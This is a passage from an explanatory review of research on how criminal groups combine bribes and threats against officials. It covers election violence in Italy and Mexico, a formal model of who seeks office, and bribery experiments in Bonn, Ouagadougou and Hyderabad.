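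In national politics the violence comes earlier, before elections. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2018) uses data on the date, place and victim's occupation for every known killing by the Sicilian Mafia since the Second World War. Killings of people connected with politics, such as candidates and campaign workers, rose in the year before an election, but killings of judges and business owners did not. Regional murder rates going back to 1887 also rose in election years, but only in regions with strong criminal organisations, and not under the Fascist dictatorship, when elections did not decide who governed.

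These killings seem to have changed votes. The Sicilian Mafia traditionally favoured centre-right parties, and one more political murder in a town during the election period reduced the Left's share of the vote there by 2.4 percentage points on average. The Left's share fell by a similar amount in neighbouring towns.

The study also has some of the best statistical evidence that violence against one politician influences others. Alesina and colleagues searched about 300,000 pages of parliamentary debates for mentions of the Mafia by members from Sicily. After most Mafia killings in an election period, these members talked about the Mafia more. After killings of political figures, they talked about it less, and the drop was largest among left-wing members, who had the most to fear. This fits the assumption in reputation models that officials learn from what happens to others, because members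 who had not been attacked themselves changed what they said in public. But talking less about the Mafia falls far short of doing it a favour, and the speeches don't show that anyone received money.

Alesina and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with Daniele and Dipoppa's. In 2014, three-quarters of Italy's local politicians belonged to small local lists with no clear national party behind them, so a mafia may not know where they stand until they are in office. National parties' attitudes are easier to predict, so a mafia can choose whom to attack before the vote. Members of parliament may also have better police protection than candidates. The Wilson Center's *Political Violence in Mexico's 2024 Elections* gives the same reason for attacks on candidates in Mexico: they are easier to capture than politicians already in office.

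### Bribes and attacks around the world

*Money Talks to Autocrats, Bullets Whistle to Democrats* (How Choon, Marcolongo and Pinotti, 2024) studies bribes and attacks around elections worldwide from 1990 to 2015. It measures bribery using the Panama Papers, a huge leak of files on companies in tax havens, and similar leaks, because people often use such companies to pay and hide bribes.

Attacks on politicians rose before elections in democracies, while bribes rose after elections in autocracies. According to How Choon and colleagues, this is because violence can help a group's preferred candidate win a democratic election. In an autocracy, they argue, the vote matters little, so the group does better to bribe the officials who take up their posts afterwards.

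Bribes and threats may still go together, even though bribes and attacks rise at different times and under different kinds of government, because the two results mostly concern different people. Attacks before an election fall on candidates, who have no official favours to sell yet. The bribes go to officials, and a worldwide count cannot show whether those officials were also afraid. A group may not need to attack anybody in a country where everyone knows it is dangerous.

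The study also measures bribery indirectly. People set up offshore companies to avoid tax or protect their savings as well as to hide bribes, and an election may make the rich nervous even when its outcome is certain. Cash paid to local police leaves no record in a tax haven, so the study is better evidence about large payments to senior people than about bribes to the customs officers and judges in most accounts of plata o plomo.

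### Killings of politicians in Mexico

Researchers studying Mexico have had to account for the government sending troops to places that are already violent. *Causes and Electoral Consequences of Political Assassinations* (Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe, 2024) uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect where and when the government cracks down but must not affect the killings in any other way if the method is to work. Its instruments are the places where Chinese immigrants historically settled, which the paper links to opium growing, along with local maize prices and US prices for illegal drugs.

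The researchers found that arresting or killing members of criminal groups led to retaliation that endangered sitting mayors. In municipalities near oil pipelines, where traffickers had moved into stealing fuel, candidates were more at risk, particularly during elections and when fuel prices rose. Voter turnout hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to the gunmen targeting politicians, not voters.

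The instruments are questionable because opium growing and drug prices affect how many traffickers are in an area and how much they have to fight over, as well as what the government does there. Some of the violence that the method attributes to crackdowns may therefore have other causes.

Gutiérrez-Romero's *From drug trafficking to state capture* (2025) adds bribery to the theory. It argues that trafficking organisations use bribes and violence together to dominate resource-rich areas and resist the state. Using data on more than 500 political assassinations since 2000 and 156 lethal attacks on politicians' relatives, it finds that the organisations use violence to influence who runs for office in valuable areas.

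Killings of relatives are relevant to the price of a bribe, because officials may fear more for their children than for themselves. Colombian judges described threats of this kind. But assassination records contain much more evidence about violence than about bribes. An earlier working paper, *Why are Mexican politicians being assassinated?*, proposes that criminal groups normally buy protection with bribes and start killing politicians when they compete with each other or when the state threatens their survival. On that view, a murder suggests that the usual corrupt arrangement has broken down, much as in Lessing's model of failed bargaining.

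It is also unclear what a group gains by killing a mayor. *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity* (Lee 2026) compared Mexican municipalities where assassins killed the mayor with others where the attempt failed. Lee reasoned that luck largely decides which attempts succeed. Where the mayor died, tax collection was 29 per cent lower and spending moved from essential services to construction. Lee thinks the sudden loss of the mayor explains these changes better than the violence does, though more construction might suit a group that wants building contracts.

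This comparison cannot measure the effect of fear, because a mayor who survives an assassination attempt and the successor of a mayor who is killed both have good reason to be frightened. If both give in to the group, the two kinds of municipality will not differ, however well the threat works.

### What these data miss

Counts of attacks, like counts of murdered officials, miss the threats that officials obey. A town whose mayor has obeyed the local mafia for twenty years may have no attacks and look as peaceful as a town with no mafia. *The illusion of criminal 'order'*, a study of Mexican municipalities, makes the same point about crime in general. Criminal groups sometimes keep the peace, even in cooperation with the state, but people in neighbourhoods under their control still trust the local government less.

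Even threats that leave a trace, such as a letter with a bullet in it, may never reach a newspaper. Mayors have reason to show such a letter to the police and the press if they intend to refuse, but to destroy it if they intend to comply. This could affect the main Italian result. If better pay made mayors more likely to refuse, those in towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants would also be more likely to report threats, and recorded attacks there would rise even if the mafias behaved the same way everywhere.

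Pulejo and Querubín tried to rule this out by dropping the 271 attacks that Avviso Pubblico had marked as reported by the victim, and the results hardly changed. But newspapers may have learned about some of the remaining threats from victims too. Comparing threats with violent attacks is a better check, since a mayor cannot easily hide violence such as a car being set on fire. Pulejo and Querubín estimated an effect of 0.20 standard deviations for violence and 0.16 for threats, whereas reporting alone would have produced a larger effect for threats. Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

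Undiscovered bribes leave a bigger gap in the data. Between 2016 and 2019, the Italian authorities established about one case of corruption a week in public procurement, while Avviso Pubblico recorded about seven criminal attacks on officials a week. Yet Pulejo and Querubín describe corruption as the mafias' most common way of influencing policy, and Italian anti-mafia prosecutors estimate that about 40 per cent of procurement auctions are at risk of criminal influence. Recorded attacks outnumber proven bribes because attacks are much harder to hide.

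Researchers use bunching, invitations and subcontracting to get round this secrecy, but each can have an innocent cause. A small town with two clerks may keep a contract under 40,000 euros to avoid the paperwork. These measures can show that a town probably favoured certain firms, but not whether the mayor received 3,000 euros, 300 euros or only a promise that nobody would damage the mayor's car. Testing whether threats reduce bribes would require the amounts paid to officials who were threatened and to similar officials who were not.

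## Who seeks office when officials can be threatened

In the 2006 model, an official who receives a plata o plomo offer ends up worse off by the size of the threat, even after taking the money. People who foresee this may choose another career. They make that choice in the model's first stage, before any trafficker makes an offer.

### Office or a private career

In the model, a person's ability equals what they could earn in the private sector, and public office pays everyone the same wage, w. People apply if office is worth at least as much to them as their private earnings. A recruiter who can observe ability appoints the most able applicant, so the new official's private earnings equal the value of office. That value is w when officials face only bribes, because the bribe exactly covers the cost of the favour, and it falls to w − p when they also face threats.

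Suppose the customs officer's wage is 90, in the same units as the earlier example. With bribes only, the job attracts people who could earn up to 90 elsewhere. If traffickers threaten every officer with a loss of 50, the job is worth 40, and anyone who can earn more elsewhere stays away. If they leave a quarter of officers alone, the job is worth 52.5 on average.

The model assumes that the recruiter makes no mistakes, so the decline in the quality of officials comes entirely from who applies. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that earlier economists worried instead that bribes would lure talented people out of productive private jobs and into government.

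The government could win back the lost applicants by raising the wage to 140. But Dal Bó and colleagues think that making up for physical threats might take very high wages, and that spending the money on limiting the threats might be more cost-effective.

The prediction depends on groups threatening only officials. If a mafia also extorts 50 from everyone in private business, a private career loses as much value as office does, and the threat no longer discourages anyone from applying. The model also leaves out people who seek office for reasons besides pay, such as wanting to fight the local mafia.

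### Less able, but not less honest

The model predicts that threats lower officials' ability but don't change the share who are corruptible. An official who takes the bribe and one who can't take it both end up with w − p, so the threat discourages both equally from seeking office.

This result depends on the group having all the bargaining power. In the earlier example, where the two sides split the gains from a favour worth 300, a corruptible official gained 87.5 from a plata o plomo offer, while an incorruptible one would lose 50. With a wage of 90, office is worth 177.5 to a corruptible person and 40 to an incorruptible one, compared with 190 and 90 if the group could only offer bribes. The threat reduces the value of office more for the incorruptible person, so if officials can bargain, threats probably make officials less honest as well as less able.

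### When cheaper bribes make officials worse

Threats change how bribery affects the quality of officials. In a model with bribes only, making bribery easier never lowers that quality. If officials have any bargaining power, easier bribery raises it, because they share in what the group saves.

When strict auditing makes bribing four times as expensive as in the basic example, traffickers offer 20, threaten a loss of 80 and approach an officer only if the favour is worth at least 80. If the auditing lapses and bribing returns to its basic cost, they offer 50, threaten a loss of 50 and approach any officer whose favour is worth at least 50. Officers who were already getting offers end up 30 better off, but those whose favours are worth between 50 and 80, whom traffickers used to leave alone, end up 50 worse off.

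The overall effect depends on how many officers have favours of each value. Suppose 20 per cent of officers have favours worth more than 80 and another 20 per cent have favours worth between 50 and 80. The average loss per officer rises from 16 to 20 when the auditing lapses, so the job attracts less able people. If the values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 200, the average loss falls from 48 to 37.5, and the job attracts more able people.

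Giving officials wider powers can have a similar effect. In the basic example, a trafficker whose favour is worth 40 leaves the officer alone because the break-even value is 50. If a new rule lets the officer clear a whole container without a second signature, the favour might be worth 80. The trafficker then makes an offer, and the job is worth 50 less to the officer. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that wider powers may also attract able people who want room to use their skills. An official with some bargaining power would also get a share of the favour's higher value, so wider powers could make the job either more or less attractive.

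### When legal immunity helps

Immunity from prosecution is hard to justify if groups only use bribes, because it makes corruption safer. But it also protects honest officials from groups that threaten them with false charges. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund asked Argentina to give the leaders of its central bank immunity, because banks found it easy to sue their regulators. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, also asked for it, partly because the central bank was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to its board. He resigned after Congress refused.

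Dal Bó and colleagues add immunity to their model as a number i between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The courts catch a share θ of officials who take bribes, and they also throw out the same share of false accusations. An official who is caught loses both the wage and the bribe. Taking a bribe also has a moral cost, m. An official who takes the bribe can expect

(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m,

and one who refuses can expect

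w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p.

The table uses a wage of 90, a moral cost of 50 and a threat of false charges that would cost the officer 50.

| Courts | Immunity | Lowest bribe the officer will take | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 20%) | None | 35 | 50 |
| Strong (θ = 50%) | None | 140 | 65 |
| Either | Complete | 50 | 90 |

Immunity raises the price of a favour from 35 to 50 where courts are weak, so fewer groups can afford one, but cuts it from 140 to 50 where courts are strong. On these figures, immunity reduces corruption only if the courts catch fewer than about 26 per cent of bribe-takers. The table keeps the threat at 50, but Dal Bó and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds when the group adjusts it.

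The last column shows that in countries with good courts, immunity makes the job more attractive to able people but also makes corruption more frequent.

Legal immunity does not protect officials from gunmen, so it would not have helped the Colombian judges. The model also leaves out criminals who might run for office to escape prosecution, and they would gain most where immunity is complete. Dal Bó and colleagues have no data on immunity, and the Argentine case shows only that one central banker thought immunity would help with recruitment.

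### How bad officials and cheap violence sustain each other

Officials run the police and the courts, so their ability affects how easily a group can hurt their successors. Dal Bó and colleagues show that a country can therefore end up with either good officials and weak threats or bad officials and strong threats. Smears may work in the same way, since an accusation is easier to believe where people already expect politicians to be bad.

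Suppose that ρ, which measures how expensive it is to punish an officer, equals the ability of the previous officers divided by 40. Half of officers are corruptible, as before, and traffickers always find it worthwhile to approach an officer. The threatened loss is then 100/(1 + ρ), and the job is worth 90 − 100/(1 + ρ).

| Ability of the previous officers | Threatened loss | Value of the job, and ability of the next officers |
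|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 67 | 23 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 5 | 89 | 1 |
| 1 | 98 | Below zero, so nobody applies |

Officers with an ability of 40 are followed by others just as able. Below that level, the outcome depends on whether ability starts above or below 10. If it starts at 20, each new intake is a little better than the last, and ability rises towards 40. If it starts at 5, the next officers are worse, the threats grow, and within a few intakes nobody wants the job. In Dal Bó and colleagues' version, the group then takes what it wants without dealing with any official.

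A temporary crackdown could therefore bring a permanent improvement. In the example, the crackdown would have to hold the threatened loss below 80 only until the government had recruited officers with an ability above 10. Later intakes would then improve without the crackdown. Dal Bó and colleagues raise this possibility but leave such transitions to future research.

In Italy, a 1991 law lets the national government dismiss a town council it suspects the mafia has infiltrated and put the town under a temporary administration. Baraldi, Papagni and Stimolo (2023), in *Neutralizing the Tentacles of Organized Crime*, found that intimidation of local politicians fell after dismissals, and they think the most likely reason is that new people entered politics. They note that intimidation could have risen instead, because mafias may switch from bribes to violence if a measure makes corruption harder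 but leaves violence as easy as before. The drop fits the idea that better officials make threats harder to use. It doesn't show that towns get stuck in one of two states, since violence could also fall after a change of politicians if every town had only one possible state.

### Politicians' schooling after mafia murders

The most direct test of the entry model uses murders of local politicians in Italy. A parliamentary commission counted 132 between 1975 and 2011 and linked 97 of them to organised crime. In *Strike one to educate one hundred* (2019), the economist Gianmarco Daniele argues that such a murder suddenly makes office look more dangerous to potential candidates.

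Daniele's 2015 working paper of the same title covers about 1,350 municipalities in Sicily, Calabria and Campania between 1985 and 2012, a period that includes 43 of the murders. Daniele measured ability by years of schooling, from 5 for primary school to 18 for a university degree. He concentrated on people elected for the first time, because they had chosen to enter politics knowing about the murder. He compared the change in their schooling after a murder with the change over the same years in towns without one.

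In the ten years after a murder, newly elected politicians had 1.2 to 1.5 fewer years of schooling than would otherwise be expected, compared with an average of about 13 years. The drop was larger in the first five years than in the next five. The drop among all elected politicians was only about half a year, which makes sense if those already in politics find it hard to change careers.

Schooling also fell by five or six months in neighbouring towns, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The fall matters because a murder in the next town changes what people fear without removing anyone from their own council.

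Daniele checked two other explanations for the drop in politicians' schooling. Schooling was not already falling before the murders, and the type of party in power did not change after them, so voters had apparently not turned to parties with less educated politicians. When he looked only at towns that had a murder at some point, the drop was about as large but no longer statistically significant, because that comparison had only 138 observations.

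Newcomers made up about 14 per cent of the politicians elected in an average local election, so a small town's figure may reflect only one or two people. Schooling is also only a rough measure of what someone could earn elsewhere. More seriously, Daniele had data on winners, not all candidates. A mafia that kills a councillor may also put its own, less educated people on the next list of candidates. The party check would miss this, because they can run for any party.

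### Whether able people stop running or stop winning

Baraldi, Immordino and Stimolo (2022), in *Self-selecting candidates or compelling voters*, compared mayoral candidates, including those who lost, with elected mayors. They used the dismissal of infiltrated councils as a sudden change in organised crime's influence on local politics. They found that organised crime did not stop highly qualified candidates from running, but led citizens to vote for less qualified ones.

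This is evidence against the entry model, in which able people never apply. But both studies can be right, because Daniele studied newly elected politicians after a murder, while Baraldi and colleagues studied mayoral candidates in towns where a mafia had allegedly got inside the council. Quiet infiltration may not frighten people the way a murder does. Candidates who expect the mafia's choice to win also have less to fear, because in the model only the person in office gets threatened.

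Baraldi (2025), in *Mafia and Political Competition Redirecting Votes not Discouraging Candidates*, similarly concludes that mafias mainly influence how people vote and do less to discourage unfriendly candidates. Elections became much more competitive after the government dismissed a council, and some of the effect lasted until the third election. But the measures of competition, the winner's margin and the concentration of votes, can't establish this conclusion by themselves, because both would also change if stronger challengers dared to run.

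Earlier work by the same group suggests the opposite for some candidates. In *Mafia Wears Out Women in Power*, Baraldi, Immordino and Stimolo studied 1,608 municipalities between 1985 and 2016. They reasoned that because women are on average more averse to risk, infiltration should deter highly qualified women from running more than it deters similar men, and they found a stronger negative effect on women. An average over all candidates could hide such a difference.

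Daniele and Geys (2015), in *Organized Crime, Institutions and Political Quality*, found that local politicians' average schooling rose after the government dismissed councils infiltrated by the mafia. The entry model predicts this rise because office becomes safer. But dismissal also removes the mafia's own politicians and may free voters from pressure. Either change could raise average schooling even if fear had not kept anyone from running.

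### Pay, danger and who becomes mayor

The pay rise for Italian mayors at 5,000 inhabitants is a further test of the entry model, because it made office both better paid and more dangerous. Pulejo and Querubín found almost no difference in who became mayor on either side of the threshold. The model could explain this if the extra pay and the extra danger cancelled out, but that is unlikely. The rise was worth 37,200 euros over a term, and the chance of an attack on a mayor or cabinet member went up by 6.3 percentage points. Even if the mayor bore all the extra risk, the two would balance only if he or she considered an attack, usually a threat or damage to property, as bad as losing about 590,000 euros.

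More likely, changes of this size have little effect on who runs for office in a small Italian town. Local politicians often keep their private careers, so they may not compare office with a private salary. This does not contradict Daniele's result, since a murder is a much greater shock than a burnt car.

### Staff who leave after a mayor's murder

Municipal workers face a choice much like the one in the entry model. In Lee's July 2025 version of the Mexican assassination study, people work for the town if the pay and other benefits are worth more to them than their alternatives. Where assassins killed the mayor, the share of municipal workers in their thirties fell by 8.7 percentage points compared with towns where the mayor escaped unhurt. People in their thirties and forties earn the most in Mexico's private sector, so staff of those ages have the best alternatives.

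Lee calculated that a pay rise of about 11 per cent would have been needed to keep the workers in their thirties, though no town tried this. Lee based the figure on the estimated departures and on an earlier field experiment in Mexico that measured how strongly municipal job-seekers respond to pay. Lee notes that people in violent places may respond less to pay, so the necessary rise could be larger.

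Like Lee's tax and spending results, the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of fear, because gunmen had attacked the mayor in both groups of towns. Workers may have left because the mayor who hired or protected them was gone. The departures were also gradual, and in the February 2026 version Lee concludes that staff changes played at most a limited role in the loss of tax revenue. The number of candidates in later elections didn't differ between the two groups, but attacks could have deterred candidates in both.

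### Candidates who withdraw

Some Mexican candidates have withdrawn out of fear. In Jilotlán, a town of 10,000 people in Jalisco, two of the three candidates for mayor dropped out of the 2021 race after local gangs threatened them. According to ABC 17 News' *In Mexico's supersized election, a wave of assassinations has put democracy itself in the crosshairs*, a federal court later annulled the remaining candidate's victory because insecurity had made the election uncompetitive. During the 2024 campaign, Mexico News Daily's *The murder of another mayoral candidate puts the spotlight on violence in local elections* quoted a party figure as saying that four candidates had quit and that replacements were hard to find.

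Criminal groups sometimes scare off candidates to clear the way for their own. The Guardian Nigeria reported that gangs in the Mexican state of Michoacán were trying to "impose candidates" by choosing one and telling the others they did not have permission to run. The state's prosecutor for electoral crimes had received 39 complaints from candidates, mostly about threats and extortion.

In the entry model, the group only wants a favour from whoever holds the office, and able people stay away because they foresee the threat. In Michoacán, the gangs instead wanted the other candidates gone, whatever their ability. The resulting mayor could be less able, but could equally be a capable one who works for the gang.

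Official lists of candidates also miss people who gave up before registering, so they do not show them as having withdrawn. Espinosa Silis and Arias Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia en las elecciones*, report that the deadliest period of the 2024 elections was when parties were choosing their candidates, before anyone had formally registered.

The threats continue outside the main election years. Integralia's *Violencia política en 2025* (2026) counted 382 cases of political violence in Mexico in 2025, the second-highest total since 2018, although it was not a typical election year because the main votes were for judges and, in two states, for town governments. ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflict, recorded 697 violent incidents against local officials in Latin America and the Caribbean in the same year. Anyone thinking of running can see what happens to people in office, as the entry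 model assumes. To measure how many people this deters, researchers would need to know whom the parties asked to run and why some declined.

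## Experiments on bribes with and without threats

An experiment can show what people accept when nobody threatens them, because the researcher controls the offer. Economists have run many bribery games, but no published experiment appears to combine a bribe with a threat for refusing it. The evidence comes from games that test bribes and threats separately.

### Bribes that nobody can enforce

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, designed the game that many later researchers copied. They ran it with students at the University of Bonn, and a journal published the paper in 2002. One student played a firm and another a public official, although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The same two students played thirty rounds together, each with these steps:

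1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency, for a fee of 2 talers.
2. The official accepted or rejected the money. The experimenters tripled any sum the official accepted, because a given amount means more to an official than to a large firm.
3. The official chose between X, which gave both players 36 talers, and Y, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30.

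Choosing Y, which favoured the firm, therefore cost the official 6 talers. An official who took the firm's money did not have to choose Y, so a selfish one would keep the money and choose X, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing.

The students behaved differently. Firms offered 4.6 talers a round on average, and officials chose Y in 65 per cent of rounds. Officials who received more did the favour more often. Among the 18 pairs, one firm never offered anything, and two officials did the favour in all 30 rounds.

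Firms most often offered 6 talers, which was worth 18 to the official. Returning the favour cost the official 6 and left both players with 48. In Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, a bribe with no threat behind it only just covers the official's cost. The usual bribe in Bonn was worth three times the cost, probably because firms had to win the official's goodwill and because an equal split seemed fair.

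The firms could also punish officials mildly by lowering their offers. After an official chose X, the next offer was about 2 talers lower on average than after a Y. Offers and favours both dropped in the last few rounds, when officials had little future income left to lose. Lower offers are not a threat by the baseline test, because an official who loses bribes is no worse off than before the bribes began. But the pattern means that officials did some of the favours in this game for the prospect of more money and not out of gratitude.

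In another version, each choice of Y also cost the 16 other students in the room 3 talers each, or 48 in all. This was far more than the pair gained, yet offers and favours hardly changed. But in Barr and Serra's *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery* (2009), where each pair played only once, people offered and accepted fewer bribes when outsiders lost more. They also offered fewer, but did not accept fewer, when the instructions described the game as petty corruption. A long relationship with one partner may have made the Bonn students care less about everyone else.

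In a third version, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and sit out the rest of the game. A pair that exchanged bribes in all thirty rounds had an 8.6 per cent chance of incurring this penalty. The average offer fell by about a third, to 2.9 talers, and officials rejected more offers and chose Y in only 44 per cent of rounds.

The penalty deterred far more bribery than its expected cost would justify. Abbink and colleagues calculated that someone indifferent to risk would have accepted the risk for a gain of 9.4 per cent, and that a pair who traded 6 talers for the favour every round gained at least 33 per cent. Exaggerated fear of being caught doesn't explain the difference, because in 24 of the 27 usable questionnaires the students mostly underestimated the total risk. A small chance of losing everything seems to frighten people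 more than the average loss would suggest, and traffickers presumably rely on this too. But the penalty in this game fell on those who took the money, whereas a trafficker punishes those who refuse it.

Such a penalty may affect behaviour only while it is in force. Banuri and Eckel (2014) ran a repeated bribery game in the United States and Pakistan with a temporary crackdown in the middle, and behaviour after the crackdown did not differ significantly from behaviour before it.

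### Exam graders in Montreal and Ouagadougou

Students who know they are in an experiment may behave better than usual or treat the money as a game. In *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, Armantier and Boly (2008) therefore offered the same bribe to 125 people in a Montreal laboratory and to 166 people in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, who thought they had an ordinary part-time job.

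Every grader marked the same 20 dictation papers, and a paper with more than 15 mistakes failed. The eleventh paper had 20 mistakes and came with money and a note asking the grader to find few of them. In Ouagadougou the note and a banknote were taped inside the paper, and the grader was alone in a closed room. The wage was 5,000 CFA francs, about a sixth of the monthly minimum wage, and the bribe was 1,000 francs. Other groups of graders received a wage 40 per cent higher, a bribe twice as large, or a warning that someone would re-mark five of their papers and fine them for inaccuracy.

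| Group | Took the bribe, Montreal | Took the bribe, Ouagadougou | Ouagadougou bribe-takers who still failed the paper | All Ouagadougou graders who failed the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 67% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| Higher wage | 48% | 37% | 27% | 42% |
| Larger bribe | 66% | 69% | 35% | 42% |
| Re-marking and fines | 66% | 41% | 72% | 68% |

In the basic group in Montreal, a third of graders turned down money they could have taken without risk. Some people evidently refuse bribes on principle, as the 2006 model assumes. The model also assumes that these people would refuse any sum, but in Ouagadougou, doubling the bribe from 1,000 to 2,000 francs raised acceptance from 48 to 69 per cent. Many of those who refused the smaller bribe would apparently have taken the larger one.

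Half of the bribe-takers in the basic Ouagadougou group kept the money and failed the candidate. About a quarter of all graders in that group took the bribe and passed the paper, compared with about 45 per cent when the bribe was larger. In the 2006 model, by contrast, an official who accepts a bribe always does the favour. A briber who can't threaten anyone and won't deal with the official again has no remedy if the official keeps the money without doing the favour. A threat could therefore be useful even against officials who take the bribe willingly, because it gives them a reason to do what they were paid for.

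Higher pay made graders less likely to take the bribe, by a similar amount in both cities once Armantier and Boly allowed for differences in age, religion and skill. But graders who took the bribe despite the higher wage were more likely to pass the paper. In Ouagadougou the share of all graders who failed the paper fell from 62 to 42 per cent, so better pay reduced bribe-taking without reducing the favours. Some of that drop may be chance, because each group had only about 40 people and the failure rate also fell among graders who had refused the bribe.

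The re-marking had no significant effect on acceptance of the bribe. This is not surprising, since graders were fined for inaccurate marking, not for taking bribes, and could avoid the fine by taking the money and marking the paper correctly. In a later article on the Burkina Faso graders, *A controlled field experiment on corruption*, Armantier and Boly (2011) conclude that monitoring and punishment can deter corruption, but that increasing them may also weaken people's own motives for honesty.

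Armantier and Boly later added a laboratory in Ouagadougou. *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso* (2013) reports that several effects were statistically indistinguishable across the three settings. Experiments with real office-holders have given similar evidence. In *Measuring Corruption in the Field Using Behavioral Games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens and political leaders in northern Mozambique play a bribery game. Citizens sent bribes to the leaders the researchers had seen misusing community money, and those leaders were likely to reciprocate.

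The Ouagadougou graders were temporary workers with no career to protect, and they knew the candidate only by a code. An official with a pension and colleagues has more to lose by accepting a bribe, and might refuse one that these graders took.

### Rewards and punishments together

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund 2002; journal version 2003) studied rewards and punishments using a game without bribes. A proposer divided $2.40 with a responder, and nobody met the same partner twice. Depending on the session, the responder then had the option of paying to increase the proposer's earnings, the option of paying to reduce them, both options, or neither. The proposer is like an official who decides how much to do for a group that can later pay or hurt the official.

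Rewards alone had little effect on how much proposers gave, and punishments alone had some. The effect was very large when responders could use both. The possibility of punishment also changed how willing responders were to pay for rewards.

In the 2006 model, a group mixes bribes and punishments only because large amounts of either are expensive. This experiment suggests another reason to mix them, since each may work better when the other is available. But the responders never announced what they would do, so proposers had to guess, and proposers did not have to break a rule to divide $2.40 fairly.

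Punishment does less well than reward in groups that play together for a long time. Discover's *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* describes experiments by David Rand in which volunteers played many rounds of a game where they contributed to a common pot and could reward or punish each other. Both options increased cooperation, but groups that used rewards earned far more.

### When a threat backfires

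The experiment closest to a plata o plomo offer produced the opposite of what the 2006 model would predict. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Rockenbach gave pairs of students at Bonn 10 money units each. One student, the investor, could send some or all of this to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. In the same proposal, the investor stated how much the trustee should send back and, in one condition, could also threaten a fine of 4 units for returning less.

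| | No fine possible | Investor threatened a fine | Investor could have threatened a fine but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Units sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Units returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

The threat of a fine reduced what trustees gave back most when investors asked for more than an equal split. Trustees who faced both such a demand and the threat returned 22 per cent of the tripled sum, compared with 60 per cent when the investor had chosen not to threaten. With modest demands, the threat made no significant difference. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people cooperate less when a threat serves the other side's greed. They then repeated the experiment with 50 new pairs and showed the investors how the earlier trustees had behaved. Even so, 34 of the 50 investors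 threatened a fine.

Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so part of the gap comes from differences between those who did and those who didn't. Comparing all pairs in which a fine was possible with all pairs in which it was not avoids this problem, and the difference is then small. Trustees returned on average 36 per cent of the tripled sum in the first group and 41 per cent in the second. Much of the contrast in the table arises because trustees rewarded investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

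The fine, worth about one euro, was also too small to enforce what the investors wanted. A selfish trustee would have returned up to 4 units to avoid it, but investors who threatened to impose it asked for about 14. A threat this weak can cause resentment without giving people enough reason to comply.

The 2006 model does not include resentment, but it is easy to add. If a threat makes the official more reluctant by an amount r, the lowest acceptable bribe is c + r − p instead of c − p. Suppose any threat adds 10 to the customs officer's cost of 100. A threatened loss of 4 then raises the lowest acceptable bribe from 100 to 106, while a threatened loss of 50 lowers it to 60. Threats backfire only when p is smaller than r, which is seldom the case for a credible threat of murder.

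Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson doubt that resentment is the main reason such threats fail. They found little evidence that people underperformed out of spite. Players who could punish sent lower wages from the start, and their partners responded to the lower wages by cooperating less. The model likewise predicts that a group will substitute punishment for pay. Even fairly strong punishment did not work unless the punisher could publicly commit to it beforehand. Strong punishment announced in advance worked best, which fits the model's assumption that the official has to believe the threat.

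### Retaliation against people who report bribes

Officials can also threaten citizens. In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2013), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues studied harassment bribes, which officials demand for services citizens are entitled to, such as issuing a passport. Their 360 participants were students at three institutions in Hyderabad, India.

If the official asked for nothing, both players received 500 rupees. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. A citizen who refused ended up with 50 rupees. A citizen who paid could then stay quiet, which left a 5 per cent chance that the authorities would catch the official, or report the demand, which raised the chance to 40 per cent.

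When the law punished both sides, citizens paid without reporting the bribe in 58 per cent of cases and paid and reported it in 25 per cent. In the remaining 17 per cent they refused to pay, although paying would have left them with at least 200 rupees. When the law punished only the official and refunded the bribe after a conviction, as the economist Kaushik Basu had proposed, reporting rose to 59 per cent. The number of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 17 of 45 to 11 of 45, a weakly significant difference.

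In the next version, an official who escaped conviction after a report could spend 50 rupees to cut the citizen's earnings by 150. Citizens became more likely to pay without reporting the bribe, and 17 of 45 officials again demanded bribes. In the last version, officials could retaliate and citizens got no refund. Reporting was about as rare as under the original law, but only 12 officials demanded a bribe. The threat of retaliation therefore affected officials' behavior less consistently than citizens'.

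In the version of the Hyderabad experiment with a refund, 44 per cent of officials chose to retaliate, even though each pair played only once and the official had nothing to gain from it. That is over four times the share needed in the reputation model, where a one in ten chance that the group would punish at a loss was enough to lower bribes. However, retaliating cost the officials only about a dollar, and they made the choice in advance, on paper.

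Some citizens may have been more afraid than they needed to be. With a 44 per cent chance of retaliation, reporting still paid better on average than silence for any bribe above about 113 rupees, and the average demand was 149. The citizens couldn't know how many officials would retaliate, and neither can a real judge deciding whether to go to the police.

### What small stakes and student subjects leave out

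The experiments closest to plata o plomo each lack part of it. In Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher's (2023) game, citizens can bribe an official to avoid punishment, so the threat comes from the person who receives the money. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) covers nine countries, from Germany to Uganda, but its investors can only offer bribes, not threaten the public servant. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange's meta-analysis, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, compares rewards and punishments in social dilemmas, where people have to give up something for the common good. A corrupt favour, by contrast, usually helps one group at everybody else's expense.

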